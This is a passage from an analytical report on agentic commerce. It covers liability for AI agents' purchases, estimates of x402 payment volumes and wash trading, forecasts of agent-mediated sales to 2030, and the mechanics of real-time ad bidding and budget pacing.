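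A narrower mandate limits the damage. An agent that can buy from only five suppliers, for example, could not pay an unknown seller who posted a false product page. Waller considers purchasing between businesses well suited to delegation, partly because firms often buy repeatedly from approved suppliers within a budget. But business payments also tend to be larger, so Waller wants strong controls and monitoring for them too.

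It is less clear who should pay for the bad shoes. Visa lists four candidates: the person who delegated the task, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model, and the merchant. UNCITRAL's model rules would normally treat the order as the user's own act, which protects an honest shop. The user would then have to seek compensation from the agent's provider or the bank.

Wells Fargo has told its customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). At the November panel on disputed purchases, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This rule would give providers a reason to make agents harder to manipulate, which customers cannot do themselves. But it would require proof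 of what the instructions were, and it might not help a shopper whose agent stayed within them but chose badly.

Small machine payments are also hard to dispute, because chargeback rules are written for a single order that both sides can identify. Suppose an agent compiles a report by making 5,000 one-cent requests to 40 sellers, some of which are agents that buy their data from others. If the report contains a false figure, the owner has spent $50, but no single purchase is worth disputing, and the seller of the false figure may have bought it in good faith. Hodge adds that such payments are too small to trigger most checks and more numerous than systems built for human customers are designed to handle.

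Another obstacle to investigating a disputed payment, according to the Bundesbank, is that a language-model agent rerun with the same instruction may not make the same purchase. The Bundesbank regards this as a particular problem for payments, which rely on traceability and legal certainty. A log made at the time would be better evidence than a rerun, though it might show what the agent did without fully explaining why.

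Some large US banks are restricting outside agents' access to customer accounts. Citigroup does not let them log in or make transactions, and JPMorgan Chase has said it will block them, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. These policies leave payment approval to people, but the banks also have a commercial motive. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would benefit many customers at the banks' expense.

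The Bundesbank is concerned that herd behaviour among similar agents could turn individual errors into a risk for the financial system, for instance if many agents moved deposits on the same day. It also sees payments becoming dependent on a few protocols and platforms, many of them run by companies outside Europe. Waller raised a related choice between standards that work on only one platform and standards that work across all of them, and said that shared standards could help smaller merchants and payment providers compete. If a shopper's agent works only with one platform's approved shops, her choices are limited in a way she did not specify in the mandate.

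## How much AI agents pay and buy

Every x402 payment appears on a public blockchain, so researchers can examine them more closely than card purchases. They total tens of millions of dollars, but purchases by AI agents are probably a small part of that. Agents may already spend much more by card, but Visa has published no count of those purchases, and Mastercard has cited only a rough estimate.

### TRM's estimate

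Hodge produced one of the few estimates that try to separate AI agents from other software, for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. It begins with all the money that known facilitators, the services that process x402 payments, settled on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. That came to about $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions. Hodge then removed three kinds of payment that did not look like ordinary commerce:

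- payments from an address to itself;
- bulk flows from one or two payers;
- payments to sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers.

This left $25.62 million. Hodge used two tests to estimate how much of it agents had paid. The permissive test counted a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator broadcast its payments, the payments averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer had either bought from more than one seller or joined ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents. Possible agents accounted for 7.5% of the $25.62 million under the permissive test and 0.6% under the strict test.

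The table converts these shares into dollars, with monthly averages over 16 months.

| | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| All x402 payments | $52.7 million | $3.3 million |
| After the three screens | $25.62 million | $1.6 million |
| Permissive test (7.5%) | $1.92 million | $120,000 |
| Strict test (0.6%) | $154,000 | $9,600 |

Hodge also reports that agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. The average under the strict test falls within that range, but the average under the permissive test is more than ten times its upper end. The monthly range therefore seems to reflect the strict test, and quoting it alone leaves out most of the uncertainty.

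Both tests rely heavily on price variation. Hodge assumed that an agent tries several services while a script repeatedly pays one service the same price, but acknowledged that this could exclude single-purpose agents. The assumption could exclude many such agents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that an agent using a data service at a fixed $0.001 per request will make many identical payments. They also found that the x402 option for variable prices was almost unused.

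The one-dollar limit excludes agents that make larger purchases, so the true figure could be higher than 7.5%. Payments above $1 made up about 95% of the value moved through x402 in early 2026, crypto.news reported, citing the analysis company Chainalysis. The tests can also overcount, because a script that bought from two sellers at varying prices for several months would pass as an agent.

### How much of x402 is real trade

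Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, to check whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They linked wallets mainly by who had funded them, then sorted the payments into three classes.

| Class | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
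| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money stayed within a closed group | 21% | 54% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group, but some money left it | 64% | 17% |
| Unattributed | The recipient was outside any group linked to the payer | 15% | 29% |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. This is a form of wash trading, in which transactions between accounts with the same owner make activity look larger than it is. In another case, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money it received back to the funder.

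Such payments cost almost nothing to make, because facilitators usually cover the blockchain fees. Ling and colleagues estimated the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000. The payments can also raise a service's place in public rankings, which list services by the number of payments they complete. Volume fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging on 1 January 2026, although some large groups of wallets were winding down at about the same time. Artemis data reported by BeInCrypto show that daily transactions fell from about 731,000 in December to 57,000 in February.

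The internal payments are harder to interpret, because a company that manages wallets for many customers' agents might fund them all from one account, and there could be a real service behind the transfers. Ling and colleagues therefore put independent trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper limit is all the value they could not prove fictitious. The lower limit counts only payments to services in Coinbase's public catalogue from payers with no visible link to the seller. Even the lower figure may include purchases by ordinary scripts.

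A Chainalysis report from October 2026 used a looser definition of agent payments that included x402 payments in general, and counted more than 138 million on Base (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). The median new wallet waited 73 days between its first deposit and its first payment in late 2025, but only 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026. Developers may now be funding agents for immediate tasks, but wallets that pass money in a circle also spend quickly. In one such group that Ling and colleagues examined, the money came back 16 seconds after the funding.

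### Why one month produced three totals

In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Noah Levine, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, compares three figures for payments made by AI agents over the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the x402 protocol's website, x402.org. Blockchain data from the analytics provider Allium showed about $3 million. Lucas Shin, an analyst at Artemis, then removed wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or cycled money between addresses, which left $1.6 million.

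Shin's filter explains the drop from $3 million to $1.6 million, but Levine does not explain the much larger gap between x402.org and Allium. Part of that gap may come from differences in which transfers are counted. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other transfer with the same kind of signed authorisation. When Ling and colleagues included all such transfers on Base, their total was $772 million instead of $44.1 million.

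Estimates also depend on which facilitators a study includes. Ling and colleagues recognised 30, while *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) used 21 and counted $639,049 on Base. The crypto trading firm Keyrock put the total at more than $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026, according to Coin Insider's *Crypto Rails Become AI Agents’ Payment Layer*.

The $24 million may also come from a different month than Allium's figure. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* attributes the $24 million to about 75 million transactions. The only month in Ling and colleagues' data with a similar count is November 2025, which had 64 million payments on Base, including the 27 million that three wallets made to themselves. If x402.org's figure dates from around then and Allium's from a quieter month, the comparison exaggerates how much the methods differ. Levine gives no dates, so this is only a guess.

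### The size of a payment

In a longer count that excluded wash trading and tests, Artemis and Visa found $15.0 million in x402 payments over 109.6 million transactions up to 21 April 2026. For the Machine Payments Protocol, Visa reports about $25,000 over 115,000 transactions. Visa describes the average payment on both protocols as a fraction of a cent, but these totals give averages of about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for the Machine Payments Protocol.

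Visa may have meant the typical payment, since a few large payments can raise the average well above it. For example, 99 payments of one cent and one of $13 average 14 cents. But the Chainalysis data do not support a typical payment below one cent either. The most common x402 payment on Base was between 1 and 10 cents, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese article on the report. Visa is still right that card fees are too high for most of these purchases.

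Much of what agents buy at these prices is for software development. Levine's examples include a company that charges one cent to extract data from a web page. Another sells contact details to sales teams, whose agents pay a few cents per request. Some of the volume has also been speculation. Hodge found that in late 2025 much of the identifiable trade on Base looked like purchases of newly issued meme tokens, and that AI services became prominent again only in mid-2026.

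### Purchases by card

In July 2026, Mastercard cited research that put agent-mediated purchases at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports these figures without naming the study or defining "agent-mediated", so they may include orders that shoppers confirmed themselves.

If the figures are right, the average agent-mediated purchase is worth half as much as the average online purchase. Even so, agent-mediated purchases would total $2 billion for every trillion dollars of online sales (0.2%), nearly forty times all the x402 payments that Hodge counted.

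Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that agentic commerce would remain "very small" compared with the company's overall business over the following four quarters. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but, as Hobart-Williams notes, did not disclose how many came from agents. Even a tenth of one percent would be 281 million payments, more than all the x402 transactions in Hodge's count.

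Visa CEO McInerney said in September that consumers were using AI to shop but not yet giving agents control of payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). Visa sells services for agentic payments and would gain from making them sound popular, which gives his caution some credibility.

Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, was more enthusiastic in October. He described "a bit of a turning point" and credited new personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, but *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) includes no purchase figures from him. Mastercard also says that 99% of its card issuers can handle agent tokens (The Paypers, *Strategic talks*, 2026). That figure measures how many issuers are ready for agent payments, not how many payments agents make.

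### Visits, recommendations, orders and payments

A shopper who asks an AI assistant about running shoes might follow its link to a shop, buy the pair it recommends, have an agent place the order after she confirms it, or let the agent pay within a mandate without asking her again. Only the last is an agentic payment, though people may describe any of the four as AI shopping.

Shops are best placed to count visits from AI assistants, but most cannot recognise them. PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa company commissioned, surveyed 5,241 consumers and 1,185 merchants in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Only 23% of the merchants could clearly identify AI-driven traffic and purchases. Among online shoppers, 48% had used AI to research their most recent purchase, but they did not necessarily follow a link.

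Estimates of sales influenced by AI recommendations are much larger than estimates of orders placed by agents. The software company Salesforce attributed about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025, or $262 billion, to the influence of AI and agents, according to State of AI. That is a hundred times the 0.2% share that Mastercard cited. The two figures cover different periods, but much of the gap probably comes from their definitions. When a shopper reads an AI recommendation and orders a pair of shoes herself, the full price can count as influenced sales even though no agent bought anything. She might also have chosen the same shoes without the recommendation.

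Mastercard's estimate is the closest to a market-wide figure for orders that agents place. State of AI reported in 2026 that retailers had yet to publish firm numbers on agent checkouts. Surveys mainly show what shoppers would accept. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 44% of consumers said they would let an agent start a purchase if they could approve it at the end.

In the same survey, 35% said they would give an agent access to their saved payment details, and only 6% would grant it full autonomy. The wording of the question makes a large difference, since 61% said they would let agents make purchases with the right safeguards and benefits. Willingness also varies by country, with 31% of US consumers saying they would never allow autonomous ordering, compared with 12% in Brazil and 9% in the United Arab Emirates. None of these percentages measures how often people let agents pay.

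Mastercard's research suggests that more than two thirds of consumers do not yet trust agentic AI. EMARKETER's *Agentic commerce Trends & Statistics* reports that 46% of US users of AI assistants in a January 2026 survey resisted both advertising and agentic shopping in them. EMARKETER also reports faster adoption in the Asia-Pacific region than in Europe or the United States, so Western surveys may understate worldwide use.

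### What a sound count would need

A sound count would need a flag on each payment that an AI agent starts. Card tokens can provide this flag, but x402 does not. The count would also need a link from each payment to its mandate and to any later approval, so that statisticians could exclude purchases that a person confirmed.

The count would also need to exclude wash trading. Ling and colleagues recommend checking whether the money reached someone outside the payer's control, or whether a seller delivered anything. Suppose a protocol records 1,000 payments. Of these, 600 circulate among one owner's wallets, scripts with fixed instructions make 250, and agents prepare the remaining 150, but people confirm 100 of those. Only 50 would be agentic payments, a twentieth of the recorded total.

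Statisticians should publish the number and total value of x402 payments separately. Most of these payments are tiny, and a few larger ones make up most of the value, so growth in one figure can hide a fall in the other.

### Who controls the spending

The five control questions have different answers for an agent that buys data through x402 and one that helps a shopper pay by card. The card column assumes that the shopper confirms the order, as most surveyed consumers would want.

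| | Agent buying data through x402 | Agent helping a shopper pay by card |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | The developer or firm that funds the wallet | The shopper, though the agent's provider may influence what it favours |
| Selects each transaction | The AI agent, if it can choose among sellers or decide when to buy | The agent proposes and the shopper makes the final choice |
| Approves it | Nobody, for individual payments | The shopper |
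| Can stop or reverse it | The developer can stop funding the wallet; a refund depends on the seller | The shopper can refuse the order, and can dispute some payments afterwards |
| Receives the proceeds | The seller, or the wallets' own operator if the payment is circular | The seller gets the price and the shopper gets the goods |

Some developers now set spending limits outside the agent. Amazon Web Services lets them set a budget and an expiry time for each payment session, and its software checks a proposed payment against the budget before signing it, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). These limits can stop an agent from spending too much, but they do not assess whether a purchase, such as a one-cent record, is worth making.

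A developer who puts $50 in a wallet may let an agent choose thousands of purchases, but can still decide whether to add more money. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined for repeat funding received another deposit within 30 days. These were regular decisions to keep funding the agent if a person reviewed its work before each deposit, but if software refilled the wallets automatically, the developers had given up that check too.

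## Forecasts of agentic commerce and their evidence

Forecasts of agentic commerce in 2030 range from less than a tenth of online sales to several trillion dollars. The companies that publish them mostly advise retailers or investors, and few disclose enough of their method for an outsider to repeat the calculation. Much of the range arises because the companies count different things.

### The main forecasts

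In October 2025, the consultancy McKinsey published a widely quoted estimate that by 2030 AI agents could "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of US consumer retail revenue and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide (Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel, 2025, *The agentic commerce opportunity*). A footnote describes these as early estimates based on US census data and forecast adoption rates, but does not list the rates. McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce* later repeated the global range, but described it as sales that agents "could mediate". A September 2026 report by McKinsey and the trade association ICSC repeated the $1 trillion figure for the United States, according to *Agentic Commerce Has Arrived, But Not Without Complications* (International Business Times, 2026).

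The table compares McKinsey's forecast with those in Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025), Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) and EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026). It also includes two forecasts by the research firm Gartner, one about business purchases (Gartner, 2025) and a much more cautious one about consumers (*Marketing Predictions for 2026*).

| Forecaster and what it sells | Forecast | What it counts | Disclosed method |
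|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, consulting | $3–5 trillion worldwide by 2030 | Consumer goods whose purchase agents "orchestrate" or "mediate"; no services or business purchases | Census data and adoption rates, which it does not list |
| Morgan Stanley, investment research and banking | $190–385 billion in the US by 2030, or 10–20% of e-commerce | Online spending through "agentic shoppers" | A consumer survey, but no full model |
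| Bain, consulting | $300–500 billion in the US by 2030, or 15–25% of e-commerce | Purchases that agents initiate, influence or complete, unless the shopper used AI only for search | None |
| EMARKETER, research subscriptions | Nearly $300 billion in the US by 2030, or 15% of e-commerce | Orders through AI platforms, and orders in sessions that involve a shop's own assistant | Surveys, web traffic and past trends |
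| Gartner, research and advice | Less than 10% of e-commerce revenue by 2030 | Revenue that originates from AI shopping tools, including retailers' own | Consumer surveys, but no full model |
| Gartner, on business purchases | Over $15 trillion by 2028, with agents involved in 90% of buying | Business purchases that agents "intermediate" | None |

McKinsey and Bain sell advice to the retailers they urge to prepare for agentic commerce, so a large forecast may bring them clients. Gartner also sells advice, but it warned most consumer brands against relying on shopping agents for revenue. A commercial interest is a reason to ask how a forecast was made, but it doesn't prove that the forecast is too high.

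### What the forecasters count

Morgan Stanley, Bain and EMARKETER start from about the same market, since dividing each dollar figure by its percentage gives US online sales of $1.9 trillion to $2 trillion in 2030. That is a little above the $1.8 trillion forecast in a headline in Retail Dive's *What's shaping the e-commerce landscape?*. McKinsey's $1 trillion would be about half of that market.

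EMARKETER has used two definitions of AI-driven ecommerce sales. EMARKETER's *US Ecommerce Sales via AI Platforms Will Exceed $20 Billion in 2026* covered only general-purpose platforms such as ChatGPT. In July, EMARKETER (2026) widened the definition to include specialist shopping assistants and any order from a session involving a retailer's own assistant. One question to Amazon's assistant about shoe sizes can therefore add a whole order to the total. Its estimate for 2026 is now just under $50 billion. The wider definition probably explains most of the increase, because EMARKETER's *Retailers' AI Tools Will Account for the Majority of AI-Driven Ecommerce Sales* (2026) attributes most AI-driven sales to retailers' own tools.

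Bain's definition of agentic commerce includes purchases that agents only influence, but its closing advice to retailers describes AI as "completing up to a quarter of transactions". A reader who remembers only that line would think the estimate covers only purchases delegated to agents.

The marketing research company WARC seems to count even more broadly. It expects purchases with some agent involvement to reach $944 billion in 2026, according to Sostav's *WARC* (2026). MediaPost's *PHD, WARC* (2026) reports a forecast of $3.35 trillion by 2030, based on an analysis of ten countries. The 0.2% of online sales that Mastercard cited comes to about $14 billion in 2026, so WARC's estimate for that year is almost 70 times as large. McKinsey's $5 trillion, however, is only about five times a tenth of the online sales likely in 2030. Differences in definition could therefore explain the whole range,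 although the forecasters may also disagree about how quickly shoppers will change their habits.

Morgan Stanley also wrote that agents could add up to $115 billion to its forecast of US online sales in 2030, according to Briefly's *Morgan Stanley*. Most of the $385 billion in its optimistic case would therefore be spending that shoppers would have done online anyway. In September 2026, the bank estimated that agents could bring $30 trillion of consumer spending online, including travel, food delivery and taxis, as 金融界's *AI智能体争夺30万亿美元消费市场* (2026) reported. The $30 trillion is the size of the market open to agents, not a forecast of what they will buy.

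None of these forecasts counts agentic payments separately. The payments consultancy Edgar Dunn found that most agentic transactions still require a person's authorisation, according to Andy McPherson's *Agentic commerce gets its numbers*. McKinsey's total could prove correct even if shoppers still approved nearly every purchase themselves.

### The growth the forecasts require

The constant yearly growth rate that turns a starting value V_0 into a target V_T over T years is

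g = (V_T / V_0)^(1/T) − 1

SAP's *The state of e-commerce* (2026) puts world e-commerce at $6.88 trillion in 2026, so a 0.2% share is $13.8 billion. Reaching $3 trillion in 2030 would take a 218-fold increase in four years. Sales would have to multiply by 3.84 each year, an annual growth rate of 284%.

The table repeats the calculation for other targets. One is a global forecast by Juniper Research, reported by Pérez (2026) in *El comercio agéntico podría mover 1,5 billones de dólares en 2030*. The last row applies Gartner's upper limit worldwide and assumes e-commerce grows 8% a year to $9.4 trillion.

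| Target for 2030 | Multiple of the 2026 base | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion (McKinsey, high end) | 363 | 337% |
| $3 trillion (McKinsey, low end) | 218 | 284% |
| $1.5 trillion (Juniper, including business purchases) | 109 | 223% |
| $940 billion (a tenth of e-commerce, Gartner's limit) | 68 | 187% |

Even under Gartner's limit, sales could almost triple each year. Edgar Dunn forecasts 185% yearly growth from 2026 to 2030, which would bring sales to nearly the same level.

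These rates probably overstate the growth that McKinsey's forecast requires, because they start from a narrow measure of sales and end at what may be a broad one. EMARKETER uses one definition throughout, and its forecast requires growth of only about 57% a year. If "orchestrated" sales include those that AI merely influenced, McKinsey's starting point is also much higher. State of AI reported Salesforce's estimate that AI influenced $262 billion of sales in the 2025 holiday season. That figure would reach $3 trillion by 2030 if it grew 63% a year, and a full year's sales would need less growth because it would start from a higher base. McKinsey has not spelled out what it counts as "orchestrated", and its forecast could be extraordinary or fairly ordinary depending on the definition.

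### Online shopping, mobile payments and voice

Online shopping started from a similar share of retail sales but grew more slowly than agentic commerce does in any of the table's forecasts. The US Census Bureau's first estimate, for the last quarter of 1999, put online shopping at about 0.6% of retail sales. Online sales grew by roughly two-thirds over the next year. By early 2026 they had reached 16.9% of US retail, according to SAP.

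Agents have some advantages that the first online shops lacked. Schumacher and colleagues point out that nearly 5.6 billion people used the internet in 2025, compared with about 100 million in 1999, and that agents can use websites built for people. Warehouses and delivery networks also already exist. Agents mostly have to take over purchases that people already make online, which should be quicker than persuading shoppers to switch from physical shops to online ones.

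Mobile payments are a mixed precedent for agentic commerce. In China, they became common within a few years, after Alipay and WeChat built them into apps that people already used. Paying by phone in shops caught on more slowly in the United States, where most shoppers already had a card that worked well. AI agents have the wide distribution that helped in China, but they compete with a checkout that takes most people a minute.

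The limited uptake of voice and social shopping supports lower forecasts for agentic commerce. Gartner reports that use of voice-activated smart speakers has levelled off at around a quarter of consumers over the past five years, which limits how many people could shop through them. Social commerce, in which people buy without leaving a social media platform, made up less than 7% of e-commerce after five years of investment by brands. If agentic commerce followed the same pattern, it would stay below Gartner's limit.

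### Checkout inside a chat

OpenAI's Instant Checkout, introduced in autumn 2025, was the most prominent trial of buying inside a chat. It let ChatGPT users pay a merchant without leaving the conversation. OpenAI had to scale the feature back in 2026, according to *What is agentic commerce*, a guide for merchants by the software company The Droids on Roids.

Sending shoppers to the merchant's own site has worked better than it did at first. MarketScale's *Zero click commerce* cites Adobe's finding that visitors from AI services bought something 42% more often than other visitors in March 2026, whereas a year earlier they had bought less often. *Why the Mall of the Future Won't Have a Parking Lot* (Webster, 2026) gives a later figure of 54%. Part of the difference may be selection, since someone who has already compared shoes in a chat is closer to buying than someone who is browsing.

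These figures cover purchases on merchants' sites, so they don't measure how well checkout inside a chat converted. But they do give merchants a reason to keep checkout on their own sites, since a shop that receives ready buyers from ChatGPT has little to gain by moving checkout into the chat. Bain advises retailers to keep as much control of checkout as they can.

Karan Katyal, who runs agentic commerce at the payment company Adyen, also thinks finding products is the part that works. Asked in June 2026 to rate the industry's progress from zero to five, he gave it 0.5 and expected 1.5 a year later (PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026)). He attributed the slow progress more to unreadable product catalogues, fraud, liability and competing protocols than to the AI.

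OpenAI's retreat counts against the idea that people would soon do much of their shopping inside a chat. It is weak evidence about forecasts that include purchases completed elsewhere. One such forecast was fairly accurate over a short period. In November 2025, Salesforce predicted that AI agents would influence $73 billion of Cyber Week sales, and it later reported $67 billion, according to *Morph's Agentic Economy Report Predicts AI Agents Will Drive $500 Billion*. However, Salesforce made the prediction only days before the sales began and measured the result itself.

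### The case for fast growth

A popular new agent can change the market within weeks. Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026, and people downloaded it five million times in 22 days, according to *发布23天引爆消费级Agent* (李). ChatGPT's app took 56 days to reach that number. *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) reports that by Cyber Week, the security company HUMAN attributed about 70% of agentic retail activity to Muse. This is a share of agents' activity, not of sales, but it shows how quickly one company can come to account for most of that activity.

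Sellers may welcome agents because selling through them is cheap. Morgan Stanley estimates that, per dollar of sales, merchants spend five to ten times as much on search advertising as some agent platforms charged in commission in early 2026. But low commissions make it harder to cover the cost of running agents. In one Morgan Stanley scenario, Meta's Muse has 100 million users in 2028 and earns about $1.3 billion from their shopping queries. At the bank's lowest estimate of running costs, $3 per user per month, serving those users would cost $3.6 billion a year. Meta can subsidise Muse from advertising for a long time, but smaller companies may not be able to do the same.

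Better models will also help. Agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so comparing shoes is well within their abilities. But if Katyal is right about the obstacles, further gains in ability will raise sales only as shops, banks and shoppers adapt.

Businesses could move faster than households because repeat purchases from approved suppliers are easier to delegate. Hobart-Williams reports that Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses to catch on commercially. Gartner's $15 trillion forecast for 2028 still looks very ambitious. MarketScale cites a Boston Consulting Group finding that only 18% of business-to-business companies call their use of AI in commerce "advanced".

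Households may take longer to hand over the decision to buy. Gartner classes 13% of Americans as open to letting agents act for them, and only 54% of that group, or about 7% of Americans, would let AI complete a purchase automatically.

### What to watch by the end of 2028

Total sales will not quickly show which forecast is more accurate. At a constant growth rate from the 0.2% base, agents' share of world e-commerce in 2027 would be about 0.7% if sales were on course for McKinsey's $3 trillion and 0.5% if they were on course for a tenth of the market, a difference too small for such rough estimates to detect. By 2028, the shares would be about 2.5% and 1.4%. If the share only doubled each year, it would be 0.8% in 2028, and sales would have to grow nearly sevenfold in both 2029 and 2030 to reach $3 trillion.

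Card networks could settle more of the argument by publishing separate totals for agent-token purchases that people confirmed and those that no one confirmed. Rapid growth in unconfirmed purchases would support the forecasts of delegated buying. If only AI-influenced sales grew, the broad forecasts could come true with people still choosing and paying. Retailers' reports of repeat orders would also help distinguish changes in habit, such as a household letting an agent buy its groceries every week, from one-time trials of Muse.

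Amazon has about 40% of the US e-commerce market. If it kept outside agents from checking out, McKinsey's $1 trillion forecast would be much harder to reach without counting purchases through Amazon's own assistant. 李 reports that a partnership between Amazon and Meta would depend on who controls the shopping experience and which data flow back to Muse.

Gartner's business forecast has the earliest target date, 2028. Testing it will require distinguishing agents that choose suppliers from agents that pay invoices for orders people placed. Both could count as "intermediated" buying, but only the first kind would replace people in deciding what to buy and from whom.

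## Automated buying of advertising

Advertising is probably the largest established case of software allocating spending one purchase at a time. Companies have bought advertising this way for well over a decade. When someone opens a web page, programs can auction its ad space while the page loads, and nobody at the advertiser sees the individual purchase. US advertisers spent $162.4 billion through automated channels in 2025, about 3,000 times the total value of the x402 payments that Hodge counted over 16 months. Algorithms trade larger sums on financial markets, but they mostly exchange one asset for another, whereas money spent on advertising is gone.

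### How one slot is sold

Suppose a shop is advertising running shoes, and a reader opens a newspaper article about marathons. The newspaper can sell an ad slot on that page through real-time bidding, which works roughly as follows. The times are typical and are counted from when the page starts to load.

1. At 0 milliseconds, the reader's browser begins loading the page and finds code for an empty slot.
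2. By about 50 milliseconds, the code has sent the slot's details to a supply-side platform, which sells space for publishers, and on to an exchange, which runs the auction.
3. The exchange sends a bid request to dozens of demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers. The request describes the page, the slot, the device and the reader's rough location, and often includes an identifier for the reader. It also sets a minimum price and a deadline, commonly about 100 milliseconds away.
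4. Each demand-side platform works out which of its advertisers would want this reader, estimates what the slot is worth to them, and replies with a bid.
5. At about 200 milliseconds, the exchange closes the auction and returns the winning ad.
6. Within about half a second, the browser displays the ad and sends a notice that triggers the charge.

Payment happens later and in bulk. The advertiser typically receives a monthly bill, and each platform deducts its fee before the newspaper gets the rest.

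To value the slot, the shop's platform might predict a 1% chance that the reader clicks and a 5% chance that someone who clicks buys a pair. If a sale is worth $40 to the shop, the slot is worth two cents. *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), a quarterly study by the US trade body the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), covered 20.9 billion impressions (single displays of an ad) in early 2026. They cost $160 million, or about three quarters of a cent each. Approving them all at one per second would take a person more than 660 years without sleep. People can set rules beforehand and review totals afterwards, but they cannot approve each purchase.

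### How the program chooses its bids

The program has a budget *B* and a stream of slots. Slot *j* has value *v*ⱼ and price *p*ⱼ, and *x*ⱼ is 1 if the program wins it and 0 if it does not. The problem is to

maximise Σ *v*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, subject to Σ *p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *B*.

The solution is to buy the slots with the most value per dollar until the money runs out. This requires a cut-off, λ, the minimum value per dollar that makes a slot worth buying. The program should buy slot *j* if *v*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ is above λ, or equivalently if its price, *p*ⱼ, is below *v*ⱼ/λ.

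In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The winner's own bid does not affect the price, so the program can bid *v*ⱼ/λ. It then wins every slot that costs less than this and loses every slot that costs more. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, derives this kind of rule from a linear program. In the derivation, λ is the extra value that one more dollar of budget would buy, so a scarcer budget means a higher λ and lower bids.

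Suppose the shoe shop has $11 to spend on five lots of 1,000 impressions, and λ is 2.4.

| Time | Expected sales | Highest rival bid | Sales per dollar | Shop's bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am | $6 | $5 | 1.2 | $2.50 | Loses |
| 10 am | $8 | $4 | 2.0 | $3.33 | Loses |
| 1 pm | $12 | $3 | 4.0 | $5.00 | Wins, pays $3 |
| 4 pm | $10 | $4 | 2.5 | $4.17 | Wins, pays $4 |
| 8 pm | $9 | $3 | 3.0 | $3.75 | Wins, pays $3 |

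The shop spends $10 and can expect $31 of sales. If it had bid each lot's full value, it would have won the two morning lots for $9, had too little left for anything else, and expected only $14 of sales.

Nobody knows the right λ in the morning, because it depends on slots that have yet to appear. A pacing algorithm estimates it from past data and then corrects it as the day goes on:

new λ = old λ + η × (amount spent − amount planned).

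The step size, η, determines how strongly the program reacts. A larger campaign might have $240 for the day, a plan to spend $10 an hour, and η set to 0.02. If the program spends $15 in the first hour, λ rises from 2.4 to 2.5, and its bid for a $12 lot falls from $5.00 to $4.80. If it spends $4 in the next hour, λ drops to 2.38 and the bid rises to $5.04. A real system would also plan to spend more in hours when it expects more readers.

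Aggarwal and colleagues report that a rule of this kind does well when the auctions follow a stable pattern. Its shortfall against perfect foresight then grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so over a million auctions the advertiser might lose the value of about a thousand slots. No rule can guarantee this if the auctions can vary in any way during the day. A program must choose between spending early and saving money for an evening rush that may not come, and it loses value if it chooses wrong. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) calls this the "spend-or-save dilemma".

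Rival advertisers use pacing too, so the prices each program faces depend on how the others adjust their bids. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that bidders who all use a common form of pacing together achieve at least half of the best possible total value, counting each advertiser's value only up to its budget. This worst-case guarantee applies to the whole market and does not protect any particular advertiser. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a case in which the bids of three programs cycle forever.

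Google switched its ad exchange in 2019 to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. The simple rule no longer works there, because the shoe shop's three winning bids would cost $12.92, more than its budget. No other λ would solve this, since winning the 4 pm lot requires a λ below 2.5, which brings the three bids to more than $12.40. If the program could foresee the rival bids, it would bid a cent more than each and pay $10.03 in total.

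Buyers' software therefore forecasts rival bids and lowers its own towards them. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) notes that the best strategy is no longer a simple multiplier, though many researchers still study multipliers in these auctions. The change makes advertisers rely on a second forecast that they have few ways to check.

### From bids to goals

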